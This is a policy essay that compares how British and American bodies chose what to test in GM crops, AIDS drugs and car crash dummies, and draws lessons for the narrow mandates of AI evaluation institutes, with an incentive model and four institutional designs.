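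### Genetically modified crops in Britain

In the late 1990s, companies wanted to sell British farmers crops that could survive powerful weedkillers. Regulators already checked whether such crops were toxic or might spread their genes to wild plants. But English Nature, the government's adviser on wildlife, worried that if farmers could kill almost every weed in a field, the insects and birds that depended on those weeds might disappear too. In 1998 it asked for commercial planting to wait until somebody had studied this.

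The government and the industry agreed to wait, which led to the farm-scale evaluations of three spring-sown crops between 2000 and 2002. Researchers used about 60 to 70 fields for each crop. They sowed half of each field with the modified variety and half with a conventional one, let the farmer apply the weedkillers suited to each, and counted weeds, seeds and insects in both halves. Comparing halves of the same field removed most of the differences in soil, weather and farming skill.

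The results appeared in a journal of the Royal Society in October 2003. The halves planted with modified beet and spring rape had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies than the conventional halves. Modified maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize, but many farmers had sprayed their conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. A reanalysis in *Nature* in 2004 suggested that without such chemicals the advantage of modified maize would shrink but probably not disappear. In every case the differences came from the weedkillers that each crop allowed farmers to use, so the trials provided little evidence about genetic modification itself.

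These were careful experiments on a single question. They did not examine human health, the effect on organic farmers whose crops might be contaminated, or the market power of seed companies. The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body that included farmers, scientists, environmentalists and people from industry, argued in *Crops on Trial* (2001) that the trials alone could not settle whether Britain should grow the crops, and called for a public debate.

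That debate, called *GM Nation?*, took place in the summer of 2003. The organisers held workshops where members of the public chose the questions, then supported several hundred local meetings. People returned about 37,000 feedback forms. Many participants did not trust the government or the companies to tell the truth. They asked who would profit, whether shoppers would still have a choice, what the long-term effects on health might be and whether poor countries would benefit. Most people who filled in a form were hostile to the crops, but people with strong opinions were more likely to take part. A representative survey at the time found many more people who were undecided.

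The debate did not change any of the tests. Its main meetings ended in July, three months before the trial results came out, so participants could not discuss the evidence and the researchers could not add anything to the trials' design. In March 2004 the government announced it would oppose the beet and rape but accept the maize with conditions, which is what the trial results alone would suggest. It also promised to make rules to keep modified and conventional crops apart and to consider compensation for farmers who lost money. Those promises addressed a concern people had raised in the debate, although organic farmers had been pressing for such rules for years. Three weeks later the company that owned the maize dropped it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

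So English Nature, a single official adviser with a precise request, did more to shape the tests than tens of thousands of members of the public. This was largely because it made its request before anyone had designed the trials, and its concern was measurable in a field. A field trial cannot measure distrust of seed companies, just as a test of a single model cannot measure job losses. The drafters of the European code of practice had at least let participants comment before the text was final.

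### AIDS activists and the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. Legislators, scientists and drug companies shaped this system. Patients took part in trials but had no say in their design.

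AIDS put the system under extreme pressure. The first effective drug, AZT, won approval in 1987 after a trial with 282 patients, in which 19 people on the placebo died, compared with one on the drug. The result was good evidence, but it was also horrifying because getting it had meant letting people die untreated. Researchers preferred "clean" volunteers who took no other medicines, although most people with AIDS needed several. The endpoints, or outcomes used to decide whether a drug works, were often deaths and serious infections.

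*Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) traces how activists changed these practices. They protested outside the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, but they also learned virology and statistics and combined moral arguments with technical ones. They pointed out that desperate patients broke the rules of trials they thought unfair. Some patients shared pills with other participants or had their pills analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo. The activists therefore argued that a trial that admitted ordinary patients and let them take their other medicines would be kinder and give more reliable results. Some statisticians had already been arguing that trials should look more like real medical practice, and the activists became their allies.

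In 1989 the FDA approved an inhaled drug against a pneumonia common in AIDS patients, relying on trials run by community doctors outside the big research hospitals. AIDS activists won places on the committees of the government's AIDS trial network, where they could comment on trial designs before the trials began. In 1991 the FDA approved the drug ddI largely on its effect on CD4 counts, a measure of immune cells in the blood, without waiting for data on deaths. The following year it extended this kind of early approval to serious diseases in general, with further studies to follow.

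Drug companies and politicians who disliked regulation also contributed to this change because they wanted faster approvals, as Epstein makes clear. But neither group had campaigned for broader entry rules or for patients on trial committees. Of the five cases, this one has the best evidence that new participants changed how testing was done as well as what was tested.

The new endpoints also had a drawback. In 1993 the Concorde trial, which followed 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France, found that giving AZT to infected people before they had symptoms raised their CD4 counts but did not help them live longer. About 92% of those who started early were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited. Some activists then began to ask for larger trials and more caution, while others still wanted drugs as soon as possible. Better blood tests later made early approval much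 more reliable, and effective drug combinations reached patients quickly from 1996. When outsiders change a test, it may take years to find out whether they made it better or worse.

The FDA also gets regular outside advice from committees that vote on whether it should approve a product. They consist mostly of scientists and doctors but often include a consumer or patient representative. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the agency departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. Daval and colleagues (2023) looked only at prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency nearly always approved drugs after a favourable vote, but also approved about a third of those that the committee had voted against. Agreement does not prove that the committees influenced the agency, because its staff see the same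 evidence and may reach the same view separately. The FDA also chooses most of the questions on which its committees vote.

AIDS patients could make a badly designed trial fail, because researchers needed volunteers who took the pills as instructed. People affected by AI mostly lack this advantage. Testers can evaluate a hiring model with invented job applicants, for example, so they don't need real ones to cooperate. AI evaluators instead need the cooperation of developers, who already have influence.

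### Crash tests and female dummies

Congress created federal car safety standards in 1966, a year after the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The law required the standards to be practical and objective, so regulators needed a crash test that gave the same result each time, and that required a standard dummy. The Hybrid III, which General Motors introduced in 1976, became the dominant one. It represents an American man of average size at the time, about 5 feet 9 inches tall and 172 pounds.

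The dummy used to represent women is a smaller Hybrid III, 4 feet 11 inches tall and 108 pounds. It is smaller than about 95% of American women, and its designers largely scaled it down from the male dummy. In the government's frontal crash test for star ratings, it sits in the passenger seat and the male dummy sits in the driver's seat. The tests do include a small female dummy, contrary to what campaigners sometimes imply, but no dummy represents a woman of average size or has a pelvis shaped or a neck built differently from a man's.

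Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall (2011) examined real American crashes from 1998 to 2008 and found that the odds of serious injury were 47% higher for women drivers wearing seat belts than for comparable men. Forman and colleagues (2019) found that the odds were 73% higher for women among belted occupants in frontal crashes. These figures compare odds, so the difference in risk depends on how common serious injury is. If 2% of men in a certain type of crash are seriously hurt, odds 47% higher would mean that about 2.9% of women are, and odds 73% higher would mean about 3.4%.

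Others dispute how much of this gap comes from women's bodies or from the dummies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported in 2021 that women more often drive small, light cars and are more often in the car that is struck. When its researchers compared men and women in similar crashes, most of the differences narrowed, though women still had more leg injuries. The gap also seems to be closing. The federal road safety agency estimated in 2022 that women in front seats were about 18% more likely than men to die in a comparable crash in cars built before 2010, but only about 6% more likely in newer ones. Cars became safer for women while the old dummies were still in use, which suggests that seat belts and airbags helped even though engineers had tested them mainly on male figures. These estimates do not show how much smaller the gap would be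 with better dummies.

Regulators have changed these tests in response to deaths before. In the 1990s, airbags powerful enough to stop an unbelted man killed more than a hundred people in crashes they could have survived. Many of the dead were children, or short women who sat close to the wheel. Congress told the agency to protect people of different sizes, and a 2000 rule added small female and child dummies to the airbag tests. The fault was hard to deny because investigators could examine each crash and say what had killed the victim.

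Progress on the wider gap has been slower. Campaigners, members of Congress and the government's own auditors pressed for a better female dummy, and in November 2025 the Transportation Department released the design of the THOR-05F, which is based on female bodies but again represents a small woman. The agency still had to add the dummy to its rules then before it could be used in official tests. Its engineers had been developing the design for years, so the campaign may have sped up the release but did not start the work. In 2022, researchers in Sweden presented a dummy of an average woman to test low-speed rear-end collisions.

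A coverage table can mark a risk as tested even when the tests represent only some of the people exposed to it. Crash testing is the closest match for this problem. For decades, a table would have shown frontal crashes as covered, although the tests were mostly about men. An AI evaluation body could likewise mark chatbots' medical advice as covered after testing it with questions written in fluent English by healthy adults, and learn little about the advice other people get.

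### Which changes new participants caused

The table covers the main changes in the five cases. A strong link means that somebody asked for the change and no other event explains it better.

| New influence | What changed in the tests or assessments | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists' lawsuit against the AEC, 1971 | Wider environmental review of nuclear plants | Strong: a court required it |
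| Separate nuclear regulator, 1975 | Study of small leaks and operator error | Weak: began after the accident of 1979 |
| Food Standards Agency, 2000 | Much wider testing of cattle for BSE | Weak: European law required it |
| English Nature's request, 1998 | Trials of modified crops' effects on wildlife | Strong: it asked for this research |
| *GM Nation?* debate, 2003 | None | No change to explain |
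| AIDS activists, from about 1987 | Who could join trials, and what the trials counted | Strong, though companies also wanted faster approval |
| Congress after the airbag deaths, 1998 | Small female and child dummies in airbag tests | Strong, but the deaths prompted Congress |
| Campaign for a better female dummy | New design released in 2025 | Plausible: engineers were already working on it |

New organisations did surprisingly little on their own to change what was tested. The two reorganisations, of nuclear and food regulation, gave the regulators a clearer purpose, but the big changes in testing came from an accident and from European law. People changed the tests when they had some power over the regulator. The environmentalists had a statute that a court could enforce, English Nature was an official adviser, and AIDS patients could spoil a trial. The participants in the crop debate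 could only offer opinions, which the government was free to acknowledge without acting on them.

They also needed a request that a tester could carry out, such as counting the weeds in both halves of a field or letting patients take their other medicines. Many of the concerns in the crop debate were just as reasonable, but they were about trust and power, and the government needed something other than a field trial to answer them. Such questions can remain "undone science" for lack of money, but in the crop case they went unanswered because the only funded study was the wrong kind.

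### How far these cases apply to AI

Legal power is the largest difference. The nuclear regulator could refuse a licence, the FDA can keep a drug off the market, and the road safety agency can order a recall. Companies therefore had to take each new test seriously, and outsiders had something to gain by fighting over it. If the British institute or the US centre started testing for discrimination, a developer could ignore the results and release the model unchanged. The EU's AI Office is more like the older regulators because it can fine developers, but its powers are only a few months old.

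Harm in these fields was also unusually easy to see. Officials could count deaths from BSE, in AZT trials and from airbags, and the United States keeps a national sample of crashes that records the sex and injuries of the people involved. Researchers used that sample to find the gap in injuries between men and women without the regulator's help. Nobody keeps a similar record of people whom a model turned down for a job or who became dependent on a chatbot. Without one, harm to victims is less likely to reveal that a test was missing, which makes the decision about what to test more important for AI than it was for cars.

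AI products also change much faster. The crop trials took three years, and the male crash dummy has been used for about half a century. The US centre estimates that GLM-5.2 caught up with a leading American model in six months. If a body consulted the public for a year about how to test a model, the developer would have replaced the model before the consultation ended. This is a good argument against consulting separately on each model, but a weaker one against consulting on the list of harms, which changes slowly. Discrimination was a problem in 2023 models, and a test designed for them could be run on every later model.

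These five cases are famous because something went wrong or because outsiders objected loudly. Regulators must also have left out many harms that turned out to be trivial, but historians rarely write about those. So we can learn from these cases how a narrow list of tests fails and what has widened one, but not how often a narrow list was the right choice.

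## When is a narrow mandate better, and what can guard against its gaps?

A body that tests for three risks well may protect people better than one that tests for ten badly, so governments can have good reasons to give their testers a short list. Kanishka Narayan, then Britain's AI minister, made a large part of this argument in February 2026 in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members are MPs and peers. The transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records his view that governments regulate better when they talk about particular harms. He wanted existing regulators to enforce existing laws against most of those harms, while the security institute studied models before release.

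### The case for a short list

Few people can find a new flaw in a browser or judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that such people could easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some tests also need a minimum number of specialists. If a credible test of biological risks takes five and a body has six, moving two to other subjects leaves too few to run the test credibly.

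That is a good reason to leave those specialists where they are, but a test for discrimination needs different people. A labour economist can design a comparison of job applications, and would never have worked on browser flaws anyway. The two kinds of test draw on the same money and posts more than on the same people. The US centre is short of both. It received $10m in each of the last three fiscal years, and Roll Call reports that a bill to establish it in law would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it can hire.

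Secrecy is another reason to keep a mandate narrow. Intelligence agencies share what they know about weapons only with people who have security clearance, so a body that invited unions and charities to help choose its tests would have to keep them out of many meetings. Narayan was sure that the word "security" had affected the institute's ability to attract certain kinds of talent. But the need for secrecy depends on the subject: a hiring test, for example, uses invented applicants, so a team without clearances could run it separately and publish everything.

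Developers' consent is harder to replace. A developer that can refuse access to an unreleased model may care what the testers look for. If testers find a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix it before release, but a finding that the model marks down women might later be used in a legal case to show when the developer knew. A body that runs one unwelcome test could therefore lose access for all its other tests. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that a Commons committee worried in 2024 that the institute, without legal powers, was already having trouble getting models. By 2026 Narayan was calling its access "unparalleled globally", and he saw no need to change its design.

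However, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes unreleased models in late 2024, when both mandates still covered societal harms. This weakens the argument only a little, because neither institute published a discrimination test of those models, and they may never have run one. A government could find out how developers would react by asking to run such a test.

A narrow mandate may also help a body survive. Few politicians oppose tests for biological weapons, but many dislike the idea of officials testing for fairness. The US centre outlived the administration that created it, and a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to put it into law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks it unhealthy for every administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. If the centre had insisted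 on testing for discrimination in 2025, the Trump administration might have closed it, ending the weapons tests too, though nobody can check this. But the narrow mandate didn't protect the centre's independence, since the White House still removed its director and officials stopped it from publishing model assessments.

### Do other regulators cover the rest?

The case for a narrow mandate depends most on the claim that other public bodies already cover what it leaves out. Britain has at least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates the use of personal data, and Ofcom regulates communications and online platforms. An employer who unlawfully rejects a candidate is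 responsible whether they acted on advice from a chatbot or from a prejudiced manager. These regulators also know their law and industries much better than a team of security testers would.

Officials from all three gave evidence three weeks before Narayan did. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), is uncorrected, as his is. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI to medicines and asked whether any of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product before release, and none could. Organisations have to consult the ICO about some risky uses of personal data, but it has no veto. Ofcom's powers apply when a service uses AI.

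These regulators therefore tend to discover a model's faults after someone has installed it. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on for work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. The commission supported his legal case, which he could not have afforded alone. Testing the software before release could have shown the developer the problem before any driver lost work.

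Stephenson said the commission lacked capacity more than powers. Its budget has stayed at £17.1m since 2012, which she called a 35% cut over ten years, although she expected a small increase. The security institute has £66m a year, almost four times as much, while the commission has to cover all of equality and human rights law.

The ICO is better placed, as it can now demand technical reports on AI models and summon witnesses, according to Hersey (2026) in *UK data watchdog to use new powers*. William Malcolm, one of its directors, told the committee that third parties would write the reports at the provider's expense, and that the reports would help the ICO see how developers build and test models to remove bias. These powers come closest to what the institute does, but the ICO's remit is limited to personal data.

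A security institute cannot rely on "other regulators" to cover every harm it leaves out, because some harms have no regulator. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the committee that Parliament had deliberately left lawful misinformation out of the Online Safety Act except where it harms children. He knew of no British organisation that regulates the rest.

A government that relies on other bodies should at least check what they cover. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor requested in 2023. He said he had not seen a single review of that kind and could not speak for regulators outside his department. He preferred to look for gaps harm by harm, and gave the example of chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover because they neither connect users nor search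 the web. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons that the government has since taken powers to include them. Looking for gaps harm by harm can work when families or journalists notice a harm, but it is unlikely to find a fault that only a deliberate test would reveal.

### Rewards for some tasks and not others

Even if a government adds checking for discrimination to its testers' duties, they may neglect it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They studied how an agent, such as an employee, divides effort among tasks when the principal, such as an employer, can measure some tasks better than others. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop encouraging curiosity.

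Suppose an evaluation body puts effort a into security tests and effort b into tests for societal harms. Ministers and the press reward it with 1 for each unit of a and 0.5 for each unit of b. The effort costs it (a + b)²/2, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. The body chooses a and b to maximise:

a + 0.5b − (a + b)²/2

Because the cost depends only on total effort, moving a unit from societal tests (b) to security tests (a) leaves the cost unchanged and raises the reward by 0.5. The body therefore sets b = 0, so societal tests get no effort even though their reward per unit is half that of security tests. The body then maximises a − a²/2, which is greatest at a = 1, where the marginal cost of effort equals its marginal reward.

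To compare remedies, we assume the public gains 2√a + 2√b, which makes the first tests of any risk the most valuable. When the two rewards are equal, the body doesn't mind how it divides its effort, so we also assume it will split it evenly if asked.

| Arrangement | a | b | Public gain minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, rewards of 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |
| One body, both rewards 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
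| One body, both rewards 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.33 |
| Two bodies, rewards of 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.79 |

The table supports two different policies. A government can split the tasks between two bodies, so that the second can't neglect its own work in favor of security tests. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. But if a second director, building and set of access agreements cost more than 0.46, the government does better with one body that it rewards equally for both tasks. Even cutting the reward for security tests works better than the table's first arrangement, because the body stops neglecting everything else. Holmström and Milgrom used similar reasoning to explain why so many employers pay fixed salaries.

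The model fits a public institute only loosely. In the model, people can move effort freely between tasks, but a virologist cannot easily switch to employment law. If the costs were completely separate (a²/2 + b²/2), one body would choose a = 1 and b = 0.5, exactly as two bodies do. Separate teams inside one institute therefore look more promising than the first row implies. Testers also don't earn a fee per finding. Many could earn more elsewhere and presumably care about the work, so a clear instruction may be enough to get a neglected test done.

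In Holmström and Milgrom's theory, a task is weakly rewarded because it is hard to measure. That explanation may hold for emotional dependence on chatbots, but hiring discrimination is cheap to measure, as the cost of a single omitted test showed. The reward for that test is low because ministers don't want the result. The theory also assumes that whoever sets the rewards values both tasks, whereas British ministers told the institute to drop one. Rewards can't correct a choice made by the people who set them, so somebody other than the minister needs a say in that choice.

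### What wider input adds, and how it goes wrong

People outside government often know how a system will fail. Stephenson gave the example of the tax authority's attempt to find parents who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, she said, the parents had not left permanently. Some had never boarded their flight. Others had come home over the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, a problem that people living near the border could have warned officials about.

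Wider input also matters because deciding which harms deserve public money is a political choice, and technical skill doesn't give testers or security advisers a greater right to make it. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, a civil-liberties group's submission to the committee, calls for an independent agency that engages people whose rights AI may affect. Narayan described the Bletchley Park summit as an "insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people on very long-term risks. He said that 250,000 people, including faith leaders, attended the Indian summit in 2026, and that governments there talked about child safety and violence against women. This is one minister's impression, and the subjects also depended on the hosts, who chose the agenda. He approved of how a wider conversation had affected the summit's subjects, but in the same session he saw no need to change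 the institute's design.

Consultation is slow. Europe's code of practice took eight months to get from first draft to final text. Participants who disagree often settle on wording that commits nobody, such as a list of examples on which developers "will draw". Officials may also hold a consultation after they have made the decision. Sherry Arnstein, an American planner, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that informing and consulting people amounts to tokenism if they have no power over the outcome. The US centre's consortium had hundreds of members, but none of them could stop NIST from rewriting its purpose.

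Unequal resources are probably the hardest problem to fix. The economist Mancur Olson showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a developer saves £10m if a test stays off the list, while a million job applicants lose £20 each. The applicants lose twice as much in total, but the developer will hire a lawyer, while no applicant will take a day off work to save £20. A consultation that counts submissions will mostly reflect the developer's view. Paying charities to take part would help, though the officials choosing them could favour agreeable ones.

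British consumer law has a more limited form of participation that avoids some of this. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, certain consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the competition authority must publish a response within 90 days. Citizens Advice used this power in 2005 against payment protection insurance, which led to a full investigation. If equality and consumer groups could make such complaints about missing AI tests, an institute could still refuse, but it would have to publish its reasons by a deadline, which would limit the delay.

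### Comparing four designs

The choice is wider than one narrow body or one broad one. Governments could combine the advantages of each in several ways.

| Design | Main cost | Gap it closes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow body with a duty to refer what it excludes | A few staff, and money for whoever receives the referral | Harms for which nobody is responsible | The receiving regulator has no money or access |
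| One body with separate divisions | New specialists and a protected budget | Societal harms that nobody tests before release | Managers or ministers take money from the weaker division |
| Several regulators sharing model access | Legal agreements, and technical staff in each regulator | Regulators that see models too late | Developers refuse, or secrets leak |
| Statutory mandate, independent board and duty to publish | Legislative time and some flexibility | Sudden changes of scope, and silence about results | The list of risks goes out of date, or the budget stays small |

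### A narrow body with a duty to refer

Under this design, a security institute would publish a yearly list of the risks it does not test and name the regulator it thinks is responsible for each. That regulator would have to say by a deadline whether it will test for the risk and what it would need to do so. If no regulator exists, as with most lawful misinformation, a minister would have to reply and could no longer imply that another body is handling it.

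The duty has to cover risks that testers never examine. A duty to pass on only the problems they happen to notice would achieve little, because a team that never tests a model on job applications will not notice how it ranks them. Obernolte has described the US centre's evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". That is useful, but it gives regulators only the tests that the centre has chosen to build.

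This is the cheapest of the four designs. The most likely problem is that a body such as the EHRC would receive a referral on hiring discrimination and reply that it has neither the staff nor access to the model. The gap would then be official and visible, but just as large. A small fund attached to each referral would help with staff, but access to unreleased models would still require the institute's cooperation.

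### One body with separate divisions

If one body has a security division and a societal division, both can use the same access agreements and computers. The societal testers could measure discrimination while the developer still had time to fix it. Parliament would have to protect the societal division's budget, because managers under pressure tend to move money to work that their superiors value. The old American nuclear regulator, for example, moved money from safety research to work on a new kind of reactor.

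The Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposal of September 2026 comes close to this design. The committee complains in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators cannot test AI systems before release and that developers deal with the security institute only voluntarily. It wants an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single independent regulator. High-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The regulator could also set codes of practice and punish companies, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

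Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's commentary, object that one body for every sector might not understand how differently hospitals and lawyers use AI. Separate divisions would partly solve this but would have drawbacks. They also point out that a new law would take time to write and could not address immediate risks. Developers also keep changing AI products after release, they note, so approval of one version may not mean much a few months later. A regulator could require a new test after any major change, but it would need many more testers.

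The committee's regulator would also start with its own framing. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the report's three main areas of risk as discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. The security institute neglects these subjects, so a regulator built around them could complement it. But if the new regulator replaced the institute, work on hackers and biological weapons might be short of staff instead.

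The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline. Privacy International is a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, so it is not a neutral source, but there is no sign of an AI bill.

### Several regulators sharing access

The regulators who gave evidence preferred better coordination to a single regulator for AI. Breeze said the choice depends on whether AI is more like electricity, which governments mostly regulate through its uses, or more like medicines, which they approve one by one. Four regulators already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in 2020. The Forum once ran a joint project with the EHRC on fairness in AI. Narayan said the security institute often speaks to Ofcom. If these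 bodies shared access to unreleased models, people who understand discrimination law could examine a model before employers use it.

Developers would be right to object if 13 regulators held an unreleased model instead of only the institute, because each additional holder adds another chance of a leak. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the model in a given year, independently of the others. If only the institute holds it, the risk is 1%. If 13 regulators do, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%.

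They could avoid most of this risk by sending the tests to the institute instead of sending the model to the EHRC. The EHRC could write the job applications and decide how to score the answers, and the institute could run the tests on its own secure computers and return only the totals. This would take a few days of the institute's staff time. The EHRC would not have to build a laboratory, but it would still need people who can write a good test, which is difficult on a frozen budget.

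When a regulator learns before release that a model may discriminate unlawfully, using the result in a prosecution or a lawsuit may lead developers to refuse the next test. But promising never to use it that way helps the company keep evidence from the people it harmed. As a compromise, the regulator could give the developer a fixed period to correct the fault, then publish the result whether or not the fault has been corrected. Software security researchers commonly do this with the flaws they find.

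Giving testers access to models but no authority may also change very little. In the Commons, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Her remark shows the weakness of any design in which testers can only advise, though it does not show that the institute had tested Grok for this.

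### A mandate in law

Ministers could narrow the British institute's purpose with a speech because no statute protected it. If a statute listed the risks, an independent board could decide how to divide testing among them, and any minister who wanted to drop a risk would have to persuade Parliament. A duty to publish what the body did and did not test would also stop an administration from silencing the body as easily as American officials silenced the US centre, though the board could hold back dangerous details.

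Congress is considering the first part of this design. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the US centre in law, with $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte, who thinks the centre needs about $100m, offered an amendment to provide that much but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more powers. According to Transformer, the bill would let the centre continue much the same work with more stability. That would protect the centre from a hostile president, but if Congress writes its present duties into law, widening them will also take an act of Congress.

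A statute can widen a mandate too. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. It would establish the US centre in law and require NIST to develop standards for detecting and watermarking AI-made content, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The centre lost responsibility for that work when Howard Lutnick rewrote its duties in 2025.

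Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more ambitious attempt with the Great American AI Act, which they released as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would also have required large developers to report serious safety incidents and added questions about AI use to federal surveys. The draft's most disputed clause would have overridden state laws on how companies build models. The override would have lasted three years and left states free to regulate how people use the models. A state could then have banned biased hiring but might not have been able to make a developer test for bias before release.

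Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, none of those the House science committee had passed had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Lau and colleagues report that by the start of December, Trahan was rewriting that bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take office in January 2027 will lapse.

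Legal status alone would not make any of these bodies effective. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend assessing a policy's legal force separately from its resources and implementation. A centre with firm legal duties but only $20m, for example, could lack the money to carry them out. An independent board would be harder to protect in the United States than in Britain. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will greatly weaken the independence of federal agencies.

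### Private auditors

Partly for that reason, the Federation, a science policy non-profit, wants to move much of the testing outside government. Under its plan, Congress would create a clearinghouse that accredits private auditors and assigns them to developers. Assigning auditors would address the conflict of interest in the present arrangement, in which companies test their own models or choose who does. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. But a developer that expects bad results could decide not to join.

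Pollution auditing provides good evidence for this kind of arrangement. Esther Duflo and three other economists, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested it on factories in Gujarat, India. Factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

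Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would also license competing private organisations to check developers' work, and could revoke the licence of any that did it badly. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, praises the bill for holding everybody to "one public standard", which is the adequate control of catastrophic risk. The licensed organisations could therefore all compete to test for the same few dangers without any of them testing for discrimination.

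The clearinghouse could have the same limitation. The Gujarat auditors began reporting more honestly on the pollutants the state had told them to measure, but the experiment gave them no reason to look for others. The Federation wants clear minimum standards for accrediting auditors, and whoever writes those standards will strongly influence which harms the auditors test for.
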